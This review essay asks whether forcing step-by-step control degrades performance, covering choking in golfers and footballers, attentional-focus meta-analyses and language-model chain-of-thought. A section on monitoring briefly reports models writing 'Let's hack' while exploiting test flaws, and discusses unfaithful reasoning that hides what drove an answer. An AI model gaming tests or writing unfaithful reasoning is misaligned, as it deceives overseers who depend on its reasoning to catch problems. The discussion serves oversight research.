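# Does Forcing Explicit Step-by-Step Control Degrade Skilled Performance in Humans and Models?

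## What is explicit step-by-step control, in a person and in a model?

Explicit step-by-step control means carrying out a task by deliberately managing its parts one after another, instead of letting a practised or learned process run on its own. Sport psychologists have long held that experts get worse when they attend to each step of a skill they have practised for years. Machine-learning researchers face a similar question, because language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps but score lower on some tasks when they do. This matters in practice because people also read those steps to check what a model is doing, and developers will be tempted to drop them if readable reasoning makes models less capable.

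### How a skill becomes a routine

Wulf's *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals* describes three stages of learning a motor skill, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1964. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do, control their movements consciously and often talk themselves through the task, so their performance is slow and uneven. Someone dialling a new telephone number, for example, looks at it, mutters a few digits, presses them and looks again. In the associative stage, parts of the movement start to run automatically and the results become more reliable. In the autonomous stage, the movement is accurate and consistent and needs little or no attention, so some months later the same person can dial the number while talking to somebody else.

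The scheme describes learning but doesn't explain it, and its boundaries are vague. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a later model of how people learn sequences of key presses, calls it "a loose interpretation of everyday observations and data".

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1981) proposed that a learner starts with declarative knowledge, meaning facts about the task, and uses general-purpose problem-solving procedures to turn those facts into action. On this theory, the learner must hold the facts in working memory, the small store for information in current use, which is why beginners rehearse them in words. Practice converts the facts into procedural knowledge, which Anderson models as if–then rules that produce actions directly.

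Anderson illustrates the two conversion processes with the example of dialling a telephone number. The caller begins with one rule for dialling the first digit and another for dialling the next digit. *Composition* merges rules that regularly follow one another, so that a single rule dials two digits, though the caller must still hold the number in mind. *Proceduralization* then builds the specific digits into the rule, which becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3." Repeating both processes produces one rule that dials the whole number. Anderson says he knows some telephone numbers this way and can dial them but not recall them.

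Anderson also recorded a student learning to use a theorem about congruent triangles. On the first problem, the student paused repeatedly, reread the theorem and matched it to the diagram piece by piece. A few problems later, the student recognized at once that the theorem applied and no longer recited it. One student is weak evidence, but the recording shows the signs Anderson looks for: the student works faster, stops rehearsing the rule verbally and stops applying it piece by piece. This progression is not limited to movement. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes a model of arithmetic practice in which people first compute an answer, later retrieve it from memory, and finally respond automatically to a problem they recognize.

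A *proceduralized skill*, then, is one practised until it runs without attention to its component steps. Declarative knowledge is slow to use, but a person can mark a fact as wrong and ignore it, whereas Anderson argues that a faulty procedure is much harder to correct. Skilled people may also lose the ability to explain what they do. *Choking under pressure* (Yu, 2015) describes practised knowledge as largely impossible to put into words. It also reviews the theory that *explicit monitoring*, which means directing attention to the steps of a skill while performing it, disrupts the routine and so helps explain why some performers fail when the stakes are high.

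### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the text so far into numbers, passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. One run through the layers is called a *forward pass*. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

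A model has the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, and this limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it produces a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Results in a transformer move only from lower layers to higher ones. A later pass can use numbers from earlier passes, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom only as a written token.

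In *direct answering*, the model gives its answer without writing any reasoning first, so it must produce the first token of the answer in a single pass through its layers. Any intermediate computation in that pass is *latent reasoning*, which stays in the model's internal numbers. A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and each token of it adds another pass. A model with 100 layers can do about 100 operations in a row before a direct answer. If it writes 50 tokens first, the longest possible sequence rises to about 5,000. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

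The term "chain-of-thought prompting" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems before each new question. One version gave only the answers to those problems, and the other included manually written working. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model replied 27. When they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The extra tokens alone did not account for the gain in accuracy. When the researchers had models write a row of dots instead of the working, accuracy was about the same as with no working.

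Kojima, Gu and colleagues then dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

Those models wrote out their steps because of a prompt, whereas a *reasoning model* does so because of its training. That training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the final answers. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward depended on whether the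 answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between markers, but not on what the reasoning said. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew much longer.

They also became hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in one passage. DeepSeek first trained its next version on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and rewarded it partly for the share of words in the intended language.

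### Attending, describing and following

Telling a performer to go step by step can mean several things. An experimenter could ask the caller who now dials Mary's number without thinking to pay attention to each key press. The experimenter could instead ask the caller to say each digit aloud, which may be hard because the caller remembers the number only as finger movements. Or the experimenter could impose a procedure the caller would never have chosen, such as pausing after every second digit.

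Each of these three demands can occur without the others, though people often conflate them. A golfer can silently attend to every part of a swing. A witness can describe a face an hour after seeing it, without performing any skilled action. A pianist can follow a teacher's prescribed fingering for so long that it becomes automatic. The experiments in the two literatures impose different combinations of these demands.

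| Experiment | Attend to the steps? | Put something into words? | Follow steps set by someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-focused condition: performers attend to a component of their own movement | Yes | Not necessarily | No, though the experimenter chooses the component |
| Dual-task condition: performers do a second, unrelated task at the same time | No; the second task draws attention away | Only if the second task needs speech | No |
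| Verbal overshadowing study: people describe a stimulus, then recognize or judge it | No | Yes, the stimulus and not a procedure | No |
| Model told to think step by step | No clear counterpart | Yes | No; the model produces its own steps |
| Model shown worked examples | No clear counterpart | Yes | Partly; people wrote the pattern it imitates |
| Reasoning model rewarded for right answers | No clear counterpart | Yes, as a result of training | No |
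| Reasoning model also rewarded for readable text | No clear counterpart | Yes | Partly; the reward shapes the form of the text |

The gap in the attention column matters for any comparison between people and models. Transformers have a component called "attention", but it only sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current calculation. It operates in every forward pass without being prompted, even when the model answers directly. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning changes what it writes and how many passes it makes, but neither change is obviously the same as a golfer focusing on her own wrists.

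### Why people want to read a model's reasoning

Developers can see a model's output but usually cannot tell how the model produced it. Written reasoning gives them something to inspect. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious passages, so that a person or another program can block or review the action. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their reasoning while exploiting a flaw in a test. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry brief, recommends such monitoring as one of several layers of defence, since it will miss harms that need no complex reasoning. The brief also suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but makes its reasoning much harder to read.

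Whether a chain of thought is useful for this purpose depends on more than its being visible.

*Legibility* is how well a human or a weaker model can follow and check the reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, emphasize checking. For them, a legible solution lets the reader accept correct work and catch errors. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask only whether the user can follow the text, and rate it from 0 (gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Confused reasoning can still score 4. They separately rate coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer.

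*Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It depends on both the model and the observer, because a stronger observer may catch what a weaker one misses. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one test in which researchers alter a model's input, check whether its behaviour changes, and then check whether a monitor can infer a matching change in the reasoning.

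*Faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. If a hint in the question determines the answer but the model writes a derivation that never mentions the hint, the text is legible but unfaithful. Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish because a direct test would require reading the model's internal computation as reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues say nobody can yet do that fully.

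Evidence that a chain of thought is faithful does not show that it can be monitored, or vice versa. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of language models computer code, another model's analysis of the code's security flaws, and the reference answer. The jury's verdicts matched human labels 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 53% of the time. An unfaithful chain of thought could not explain the failure, because the jury only had to compare each analysis with the reference answer.

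### What counts as a cost

The cost of explicit control is a subtraction:

cost = performance when free − performance when explicit

Subtracting the score under explicit control from the score in free performance gives a positive number if explicit control hurts and a negative number if it helps. The result depends on which condition counts as "free". Suppose a practised caller dials correctly on 90 of 100 tries when left alone, on 84 when attending to every digit, and on 80 when counting tones in an earpiece while dialling. The difference is 6 points if the baseline is undisturbed dialling and −4 if it is dialling while counting. An experimenter could call both baselines free, because the caller is not watching the steps in either. But counting tones also disrupts dialling, so the second comparison shows only that attending to the digits disrupts it less than counting does.

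The same reversal occurs in real data on models. Kojima and colleagues tested one model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several inferences. With an answer prompt fitted to the question format, step-by-step reasoning scored 42.1 points higher than direct answering (54.8% versus 12.7%). With the plain prompt "The answer is", it scored 2 points lower (52.3% versus 54.3%). Nearly all of the change came from the direct-answering score. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects replies that the scoring program could not read as yes or no.

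For models, "free" can mean either free of written reasoning or free to write it in any form. Comparing a model's chain-of-thought score with its direct-answering score measures the effect of writing out reasoning. Comparing its score with readable reasoning to its score with unrestricted reasoning measures the effect of readability. The *legibility tax*, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct, is an effect of the second kind. The two effects can have opposite signs. If a model scores 40 when it answers directly, 80 when it reasons in whatever form training produced, and 75 when it reasons readably, then writing out its reasoning adds 40 points and making that reasoning readable removes 5.

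## Do experts get worse when they attend to each step of a skill?

Experienced golfers putt less accurately when an experimenter makes them monitor their own swing, and experienced footballers dribble more slowly when they must keep track of which side of the foot touches the ball. In the studies that made this effect well known, the drop in performance was large. The same footballers dribbled faster under the same instruction when they used their weaker foot, so the effect also depended on the movement. Many psychologists think it explains *choking under pressure*, which means performing below one's skill level when a good result matters most. The evidence for that explanation is more mixed.

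### Why watching a routine might break it

Baumeister proposed in 1984 that pressure makes people self-conscious and that they then try to control their movements deliberately. In his view this fails because "consciousness does not contain the knowledge of these skills". *Attentional Focus, Dispositional Reinvestment, and Skilled Motor Performance Under Pressure* (Jackson, Ashford and Norsworthy, 2006) describes his test of the idea, in which participants moved a ball along a slight incline by separating two rods. People who scored low on a self-consciousness questionnaire did better than high scorers when nothing was at stake, but pressure harmed the low scorers more. He thought this was because habitually self-conscious people are used to performing with their attention on themselves.

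In 1992, Masters proposed a related theory called *reinvestment*. Under pressure, performers go back to the explicit rules they learned as beginners and use them to control the movement. A person who never learned such rules would have nothing to reinvest, and Masters found that people who had learned with little explicit knowledge held up better under stress. He and two colleagues later wrote a 20-item questionnaire to measure the tendency. They took 12 items from the questionnaire Baumeister had used, yet they found that high scorers were the ones who failed under pressure. In both theories, attention to the steps causes the failure, but the theories differ on who is prone to it.

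Beilock and Carr (2001) grouped both theories under the name "explicit monitoring". The label covers watching a movement and trying to control it, but a golfer could watch her wrists without trying to steer them. Most of the experiments ask people only to watch and report, and the researchers infer that watching leads to interference.

*When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) credits Masters with the usual account of how the interference works. Practice joins many small steps into one routine, like the single rule that dials the whole of Mary's number. Attending to the steps breaks the routine back into separate units. The performer must then start each unit separately, which takes time and allows errors at transitions that the intact routine didn't have.

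A performer could be very reliable at every step and still get noticeably worse overall. As an invented example, suppose attention splits a putting stroke into six units with five joins between them, and each join goes right 98% of the time. If the joins are independent, all five go right on only about 90% of strokes (0.98⁵).

### What experts remember of a putt

If experts perform a putt as one routine, they should be able to explain putting in general but remember little about the putt they have just made. Beilock and Carr tested this in the first of four experiments, reprinted in Beilock's *When Performance Fails* (2003). Members of a university golf team listed an average of 8.4 steps when they described a typical putt, but 5.6 when they described their last one. Students new to golf listed an average of 5.6 steps for a typical putt and 7.7 for their last one.

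In the second experiment, half of the 36 experienced golfers used a putter with an S-shaped shaft and oddly distributed weight. They putted less accurately than the experts with a normal putter and remembered more of the stroke. The type of putter made no significant difference to novices' accuracy or memory. Beilock and Carr called the experts' poor recall "expertise-induced amnesia". Jackson and colleagues suggest that "inattention" would be a better word, since the experts knew the steps but had not been attending to them.

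These results support the idea that experts don't normally attend to the steps of a skill. But they don't show that attending to the steps makes experts perform worse, because a bent putter would spoil an expert's stroke whatever she was thinking about.

### Golfers, footballers and the weaker foot

Beilock and colleagues tested the harm directly. They recruited 21 students who had played at least two years of school team golf or had a handicap below 8. The golfers putted from nine spots, each 1.2 to 1.5 metres from a square of tape, and tried to stop the ball on the tape. After 20 practice putts, each golfer made 20 in a skill-focused condition and 20 in a dual-task condition, with half starting in each.

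In the skill-focused condition, golfers monitored their swing and said "stop" at the exact moment the club head finished its follow-through. In the dual-task condition, they listened to tones and said "tone" whenever they heard the target tone. Both conditions required them to wait for an event and say a word, but the event was part of the swing only in the skill-focused condition.

The balls stopped an average of 15.09 cm from the target in practice, 13.74 cm in the dual-task condition and 19.44 cm in the skill-focused condition. Attending to the swing increased this distance by 4.35 cm compared with practice and 5.70 cm compared with listening for tones. Both differences were large relative to the variation among golfers (0.94 and 1.26 standard deviations; researchers usually count 0.8 as large). The small advantage of the dual-task condition over practice could easily have been due to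 chance.

The golfers missed fewer than one target tone in 25, and those who missed more tones also tended to putt worse, so they were not protecting their putting by ignoring the tones. Speaking can't explain the poor skill-focused putts either, because the golfers spoke at the end of the follow-through, after the ball had left the club. The disruption must have happened earlier, while they were paying attention to the swing and waiting for it to end.

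The second experiment tested a continuous movement, dribbling a football, in ten experienced players, who averaged 13 years of competitive play, and ten novices. They dribbled through a 10.5-metre slalom of six cones. All 20 were right-footed, and each used only the right foot on some runs and only the left on others. In the skill-focused condition, they heard occasional tones and reported after each one whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot. In the dual-task condition, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it. The table gives their mean slalom times in seconds.

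| Players and foot | Practice | Skill-focused | Dual-task | Skill-focused minus dual-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 | −0.89 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 | −1.17 |
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 | +1.83 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 | −1.20 |

Experienced players took 1.83 seconds longer to dribble with their right foot when they attended to it, which brought them close to the novices' speed. With their left foot, they were 1.20 seconds faster when they attended to it, much as the novices were. When attending to the foot they were using, they even dribbled faster with their weaker left foot than with their stronger right.

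The last row of the table is the most telling result in the study. Experts and novices differ in fitness, confidence and much else, so comparing them always leaves room for other explanations. If the experienced players had slowed down because they resented being told how to concentrate, or because reporting on the foot was harder than listening for "thorn", they would have slowed down with the left foot as well. Since the same people did the same tasks on the same course, the reversal points to something about the movement itself, and the obvious candidate is how thoroughly they had practised it.

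The argument assumes that left-foot dribbling had not become automatic for these players, but the researchers had no separate measure of this. They inferred it from the players' slower left-foot times in practice and from remarks such as "dribbling with my left foot is the worst". Yet the players were not beginners with their left feet, since in practice they dribbled more than two seconds faster with them than the novices did with their right. The average for each foot in each condition also rests on only two runs per player. The next section discusses how much can be concluded from such small samples.

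Beilock and colleagues limit their claim to performance in the moment. An expert who wants to change a faulty technique may have to break the routine into steps and perform worse for a while. Thinking about strategy or how the last shot went is also different from monitoring the steps, and Beilock and colleagues suggest it may even help experts by keeping their attention off the movement.

### What changes in the movement

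A putt can miss for many reasons, so the score alone is weak evidence of how attention affected the stroke. In batting experiments in 2004, Gray recorded the swing as well as the result. Skilled baseball players hit simulated pitches, and in one condition they judged whether the bat was moving up or down when a tone sounded. *Links Between Attention, Performance Pressure, and Movement in Skilled Motor Action* (Gray, 2011) reports that experts hit worse when they had to attend to the swing, while less skilled players hit worse when a task drew their attention away from it.

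Gray then offered players money and added social pressure to do well. They made fewer hits, and the timing of the stages of their swing varied more between attempts. They also became better at judging which way the bat was moving. This is unusually direct evidence that pressure turns attention towards the movement, because Gray measured the players' awareness of their swing separately from how well they hit. It doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the misses, since pressure might have produced both. The evidence for a causal link comes from the other condition, in which the experimenter directed players' attention to the swing and they also made fewer hits.

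Expert golfers putt farther by making a longer stroke, whereas novices tend to make a faster one. Gray describes an experiment conducted with Beilock in which experts in a skill-focused condition relied less on the length of the stroke and more on its speed. This shift towards the novices' method statistically accounted for at least part of their loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, golfers had to stop mid-stroke if they heard a sound, which played on some trials. Experts putted worse than usual even on trials without the sound, apparently because having to be ready to stop kept their attention on the stroke.

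Going back to the beginners' method is somewhat different from making errors at the joins between steps. An expert who returns to controlling distance by speed might do so smoothly. Both could happen at once, but evidence of the first is not automatically evidence of the second.

Gray interprets a wide range of findings as a return to an earlier stage of learning, but some fit this interpretation better than others. Attending to the movement makes the timing of a batter's swing more variable but the joint movements of dart throwers less variable. Gray argues that variation helps in some parts of a movement and hurts in others. Long jumpers, for example, adjust their last few strides so that they still hit the take-off board. This is reasonable, but a theory that allows for both more and less variation needs to predict which will occur. Two of the studies he cites, on rock climbing and on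 putting, also tested novices, who had not yet reached a later stage and so could not return to an earlier one.

Attention to something outside the body may have a different effect. *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007) reports a later batting simulation in which highly skilled players did best when they attended to the ball leaving the bat.

### Training people for pressure

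Choking may also occur without any monitoring of the movement. According to *distraction theory*, pressure causes worries about the result, which take up working memory that the task needs. A student who keeps thinking about failing an exam, for example, has less working memory left for the sum in front of her. This theory attributes choking to too little attention to the task, whereas explicit monitoring theory attributes it to too much.

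Beilock and Carr reasoned that people should benefit from practising while distracted if distraction causes choking, and from practising while watched if self-consciousness causes it. In their third experiment, 54 students with little or no golf experience made 270 practice putts each. One group practised normally, another listened for a target word while putting, and a third putted in front of a video camera after hearing that golf teachers would study the recordings.

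All three groups then made 18 ordinary putts and 18 under pressure, with the recorded words and the camera switched off. Before the pressured putts, the experimenter offered each student five dollars for improving by 20%, but only if a partner improved as well, and said the partner already had. Under pressure, the students who had practised normally or with the word list putted worse. Those who had practised on camera putted slightly better, though that improvement could have been chance.

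Another 54 students received the same kinds of training in "alphabet arithmetic", where a problem such as A + 2 means counting two letters on from A to reach C. None of these groups choked under pressure; they all answered faster, and their accuracy held steady. Beilock and Carr argue that people either count through the alphabet or recall the answer, and that both involve conscious knowledge, so there is no unconscious routine for attention to disrupt.

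The fourth experiment tested 32 beginners early and late in their training. After only 27 putts, pressure improved accuracy in both the group that practised on camera and the group that practised with the word list. After 225 more, pressure helped the camera group but harmed the word-list group. Explicit monitoring theory predicts this pattern, because beginners need to attend to the steps. A simpler explanation, that people try harder for money, also fits the early improvement but not the later difference between the groups.

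The training results count against distraction theory, at least for putting. They are weaker evidence that the camera group learned to cope with watching their own movements, because nobody measured where the trainees directed their attention. The trainees may instead have got used to feeling nervous while putting, which could also have protected them.

A finding by Lewis and Linder (1997) makes distraction an even less likely cause of choking. Golfers who counted backwards from 100 while putting under pressure choked less than those who only putted. If worry harms putting by using up working memory, counting backwards should have made them choke more. Beilock and Carr think it helped by keeping the golfers' minds off the stroke.

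Jackson and colleagues combined the attention tasks with pressure in a test of 34 field hockey players, who dribbled a ball through a slalom. In the skill-focused condition, players reported whether their left palm faced up or down whenever a tone sounded. In the dual-task condition, they said a random letter instead. To add pressure, a stranger filmed the players, supposedly for a film that the sport's governing body would distribute nationally. The players were slowest when attending to their hands and fastest when saying letters, as the footballers had been with their stronger foot. During ordinary dribbling, pressure also slowed players who scored high on Masters's questionnaire by half a second more than it slowed low scorers.

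Contrary to prediction, pressure slowed the players in the skill-focused condition. If pressure does harm by drawing attention to the hands, a player who already attends to her hands should have nothing more to lose from it. Pressure also slowed the players in the dual-task condition, where saying random letters should have kept their minds off their hands. Pressure may intensify monitoring that is already under way, or the players may have monitored themselves between tones, but pressure may also do harm in some other way.

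### Being watched and playing for a prize

Distraction theory fits mental arithmetic better. In the main experiments of her dissertation, Beilock gave people modular arithmetic problems, in which they judged whether the difference between two numbers was exactly divisible by a third number. Pressure reduced accuracy on the hardest problems, where people had to hold several intermediate results in mind. It didn't reduce accuracy on easy problems, or on hard ones that people had practised 50 times and could answer from memory. Practice therefore protects arithmetic from pressure, although it makes putting more vulnerable.

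In *Choking Under Pressure: Multiple Routes to Skill Failure*, DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) proposed that pressure comes in different forms. They thought it odd that pressure should disrupt arithmetic through distraction but golf through monitoring just because the tasks differ. *Monitoring pressure* comes from being watched and judged, and it draws attention to how one is performing. *Outcome pressure* comes from a reward that depends on the result, and it draws attention away from the task to the prize and the chance of losing it. The two often occur together, as when a crowd watches a golfer putt for a title.

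On this view, outcome pressure should harm tasks that need working memory, and monitoring pressure should harm tasks that people perform best without conscious control. To test this, the researchers needed tasks of both kinds that were otherwise similar. They used 16 pictures of symbols on a coloured square, which varied in background colour, symbol colour, symbol shape and number of symbols. Students learned to sort the pictures into category A or B by being told whether each answer was right.

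Sometimes a single feature determined the category. For example, red symbols always belonged in A. People learn such a category by testing rules one after another, which takes working memory. In the other kind of category, each of three features had one value that favoured A and one that favoured B, and a picture belonged in A if at least two features favoured A. Few people work that out in words. Most seem to learn it gradually from the feedback, without conscious rules.

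As proposed, outcome pressure harmed learning of the one-feature categories, and monitoring pressure harmed learning of the three-feature ones. In another experiment, monitoring pressure harmed performance on a key-pressing task in which people respond to a repeating pattern of positions on a screen. The distinction between outcome and monitoring pressure also explains why, in an earlier study by Markman and colleagues, a cash incentive with no camera or audience had *improved* learning of the categories that are hard to put into words.

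These tasks isolate the difference well, but none of the students had years of practice to disrupt. In the category experiments, people sorted at most 200 pictures before moving on to a new category. Researchers use the tasks to stand in for skills such as putting because they think both involve a similar kind of learning.

Beilock and Carr's golfers are hard to fit into DeCaro and colleagues' scheme. In the pressure test, the golfers could earn money and had a partner who depended on the result, while the camera was off. Under the scheme, this is outcome pressure, which should not have affected practised putting, yet putting got worse. The golfers may have felt watched because an experimenter was in the room, but the experimenter had also been there for the putts without pressure.

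*Pressure in the spotlight* (Pennanen and Oksama, 2026) reports mixed results from other tests of this division. In one study, table-tennis players had to choose a type of shot and then hit it accurately. Outcome pressure harmed only their choices and monitoring pressure harmed only their shots, as the division predicts. But another study found that monitoring pressure alone can harm performance on a standard test of attentional control, and a third found that outcome pressure alone can harm simple movements.

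Pennanen and Oksama ran a new test on 30 students. Each student watched four pointers moving across a screen and clicked a button whenever one reached its target. The pointers reached their targets at different rates, so the students had to keep deciding where to look. They did the task alone, alone with a voucher and an invented partner at stake, and with the experimenter filming from behind, in an order that varied between students. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered their prediction that the voucher would lower scores and filming would not, because the task depends on deliberate control of attention.

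Neither kind of pressure had a detectable effect on the students' scores or gaze. The average score was 126.1 without pressure, 123.5 with filming and 128.4 with the voucher, and the students divided their gaze among the pointers in much the same way in all three conditions. Their pupils widened under both kinds of pressure, which suggests some stress, but they did not report significantly more anxiety. Some later said they had been a little sceptical of what the experimenter said to put them under pressure.

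The researchers then looked only at the half of the students (15) whose pupils had widened most. Filming lowered their average score from 135.8 to 108.8, while the voucher made no significant difference. The students clicked too early more often when the experimenter was filming, and Pennanen and Oksama suggest that self-consciousness disturbed their practised control of the mouse.

That would fit explicit monitoring theory but is weak evidence for it. The researchers chose the subgroup after the planned tests had found nothing, did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and had predicted that filming would do no harm. They also did not measure the mouse movements. They point out that anxiety could instead make people click early by weakening their ability to hold back a response. The planned tests could easily have missed a small effect, since a sample of 30 gives roughly an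 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized one.

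## How strong is the human evidence once bias and poor controls are counted?

The evidence that experts get worse when they attend to their movements is weaker than one would expect from the number of published experiments. The largest related literature compares focusing on one's body with focusing on what the movement achieves, and the average difference nearly disappears when researchers correct for unpublished results. That correction doesn't cover the experiments on golfers, footballers and batters, but those experiments tested few people on unusual tasks. Some philosophers and sport psychologists also argue that experts often perform at their best while thinking about what they are doing.

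### The body or the ball

A golfer can think about her arms or about the club and the ball. Psychologists call attention to the body an *internal focus* and attention to the movement's effect an *external focus*. Wulf and her colleagues first compared the two in 1998. In one experiment, learners on a ski simulator thought about either their feet or the wheels directly beneath them. In another, learners on a balance platform thought about either their feet or markers in front of their feet. In both experiments, those with the external focus learned better, although the instructions differed by only a word or two.

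Wulf explained this with the *constrained action hypothesis*. *The farther, the better?* (Zang, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes it as the claim that people interfere with the fast, unconscious processes that automatically coordinate their movements when they think about the movements themselves instead of the effect those movements have.

The constrained action hypothesis resembles explicit monitoring theory but makes a different prediction about beginners. Under explicit monitoring theory, attention does harm by breaking up a practised routine, so beginners, who have no such routine, should perform no worse when they think about their feet. The constrained action hypothesis predicts that beginners will perform worse too, and the participants in Wulf's ski-simulator study were learners.

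*Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 143 studies. It reports differences between conditions as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the same people tried both an external and an internal focus, they performed better with the external focus by 0.26. In the learning studies, separate groups practised with one focus each and took a test without instructions at least a day later. The external-focus groups did better by 0.58, both on the practised task (retention) and on a new version of it (transfer).

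Those averages exclude results that the team classed as outliers. With all 100 performance results, the advantage was 0.38, and about 76% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. That share fell to 14% after the team removed 18 results. Some fall was inevitable because these were the results that disagreed most clearly with the average. Chua and colleagues also found no sign that the advantage depended on age, health or skill level, which fits Wulf's hypothesis better than the view that only practised skills suffer.

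External focus can produce better performance than internal focus without internal focus doing any harm. Many of the studies included a control condition with no instruction about focus, and in most of them people did about as well in that condition as when they thought about their bodies. Compared with no instruction, then, external focus helped and internal focus did little or no harm. Chua and colleagues left the control conditions out of their analysis, partly because few studies had asked people what they were thinking about. The answers in those few suggest that people given no instruction often think about their bodies anyway. That could explain the result for novices, who made up more than half the samples, but explicit monitoring theory assumes that experts given no instruction don't attend to their steps.

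### Allowing for missing results

If studies that find no difference are harder to publish, the average of the published ones will be too high. Chua and colleagues tested a worst case in which journals had published every significant result favouring external focus but only some of the others. They averaged only those other results and still found an advantage of 0.16 for immediate performance, so they concluded that no amount of publication bias could reduce the advantage to zero.

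McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, replied that this holds only if journals and researchers treat all the other results alike. A result that narrowly misses significance may be easier to publish than one that favours internal focus. If so, the published non-significant results also favour external focus too much, and the true effect could be smaller than the worst-case estimate.

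Nobody can know which kind of bias affected the results Chua's team had collected, so McKay and colleagues fitted 36 models to them. The models covered every combination of three assumptions: whether there is an average effect, whether the true effect varies between studies, and which of eight kinds of bias, if any, is present (2 × 2 × 9 = 36).

Six of the bias models assume that a study's chance of publication depends on the statistical significance of its result and, in most of them, on the result's direction. The other two use the precision of each study. Small studies give noisy results, which should scatter evenly around the truth. If small studies report larger benefits than big ones, these two models attribute the excess to missing results and estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. McKay and colleagues then averaged all 36 models, giving more weight to those that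 fitted the data better.

The table compares the published averages with the corrected ones. For muscle activity, a positive number means that people used their muscles more efficiently with an external focus. The "distance effect" is the advantage of focusing on something far from the body over something near it.

| Outcome | Chua and colleagues, outliers removed | McKay and colleagues, corrected (95% interval) | Bayes factor favouring no average effect |
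|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 (0 to 0.17) | 5.75 |
| Retention | 0.58 | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.74) | 1.3 |
| Transfer | 0.58 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.62) | 1.8 |
| Muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 (−0.35 to 0.69) | 2.1 |
| Distance effect | 0.22 | −0.01 (−0.38 to 0.30) | 3.8 |

A *Bayes factor* measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Someone who began with even odds on whether external focus helps immediate performance should end up about 85% confident that it has no average effect. For retention, the same person's confidence that there is no average effect should rise from 50% to only 57%, and the interval still includes a fairly large benefit.

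The evidence that some results are missing is stronger than the evidence that the effect is zero. For immediate performance, models that assumed publication bias fitted the data more than 160,000 times better than models that didn't, and for the other outcomes they fitted between 6 and 31 times better. It is less certain how much this bias inflates the estimated benefit. Small studies may report bigger effects for other reasons, such as using different tasks, in which case the models could overestimate the bias. McKay and colleagues accept that they may have overcorrected and conclude that nobody knows whether external focus brings a meaningful benefit.

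Researchers who measure several things may present the most impressive one as their main result, and Chua's team had usually used the main result. To test whether this exaggerated the effect, McKay and colleagues also extracted the other retention measures from the same studies. These averaged 0.60, against 0.74 for the ones Chua's team had chosen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the distortion therefore probably arose before publication, so readers could not have detected it by checking every measure in the published papers.

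### An average near zero can hide large effects

Focus may still matter in some situations, even though the corrected average effect is 0.01. McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effect on immediate performance varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.8 and +0.8, so internal focus would be clearly better in some situations and clearly worse in others. Nobody has identified these situations. Some of the variation may also come from differences in method or from mistakes in the original data.

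Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, examined the spread of the same 200 results. Fourteen of the 100 performance results favoured internal focus, as did 7 of 49 for retention and 7 of 23 for transfer. They estimated that the true effect on performance in a new study would probably fall between −0.33 and 1.09. The ranges for all other outcomes also included zero. These figures come from the published results without correction, so the real share of contrary results is higher if unfavourable studies are missing.

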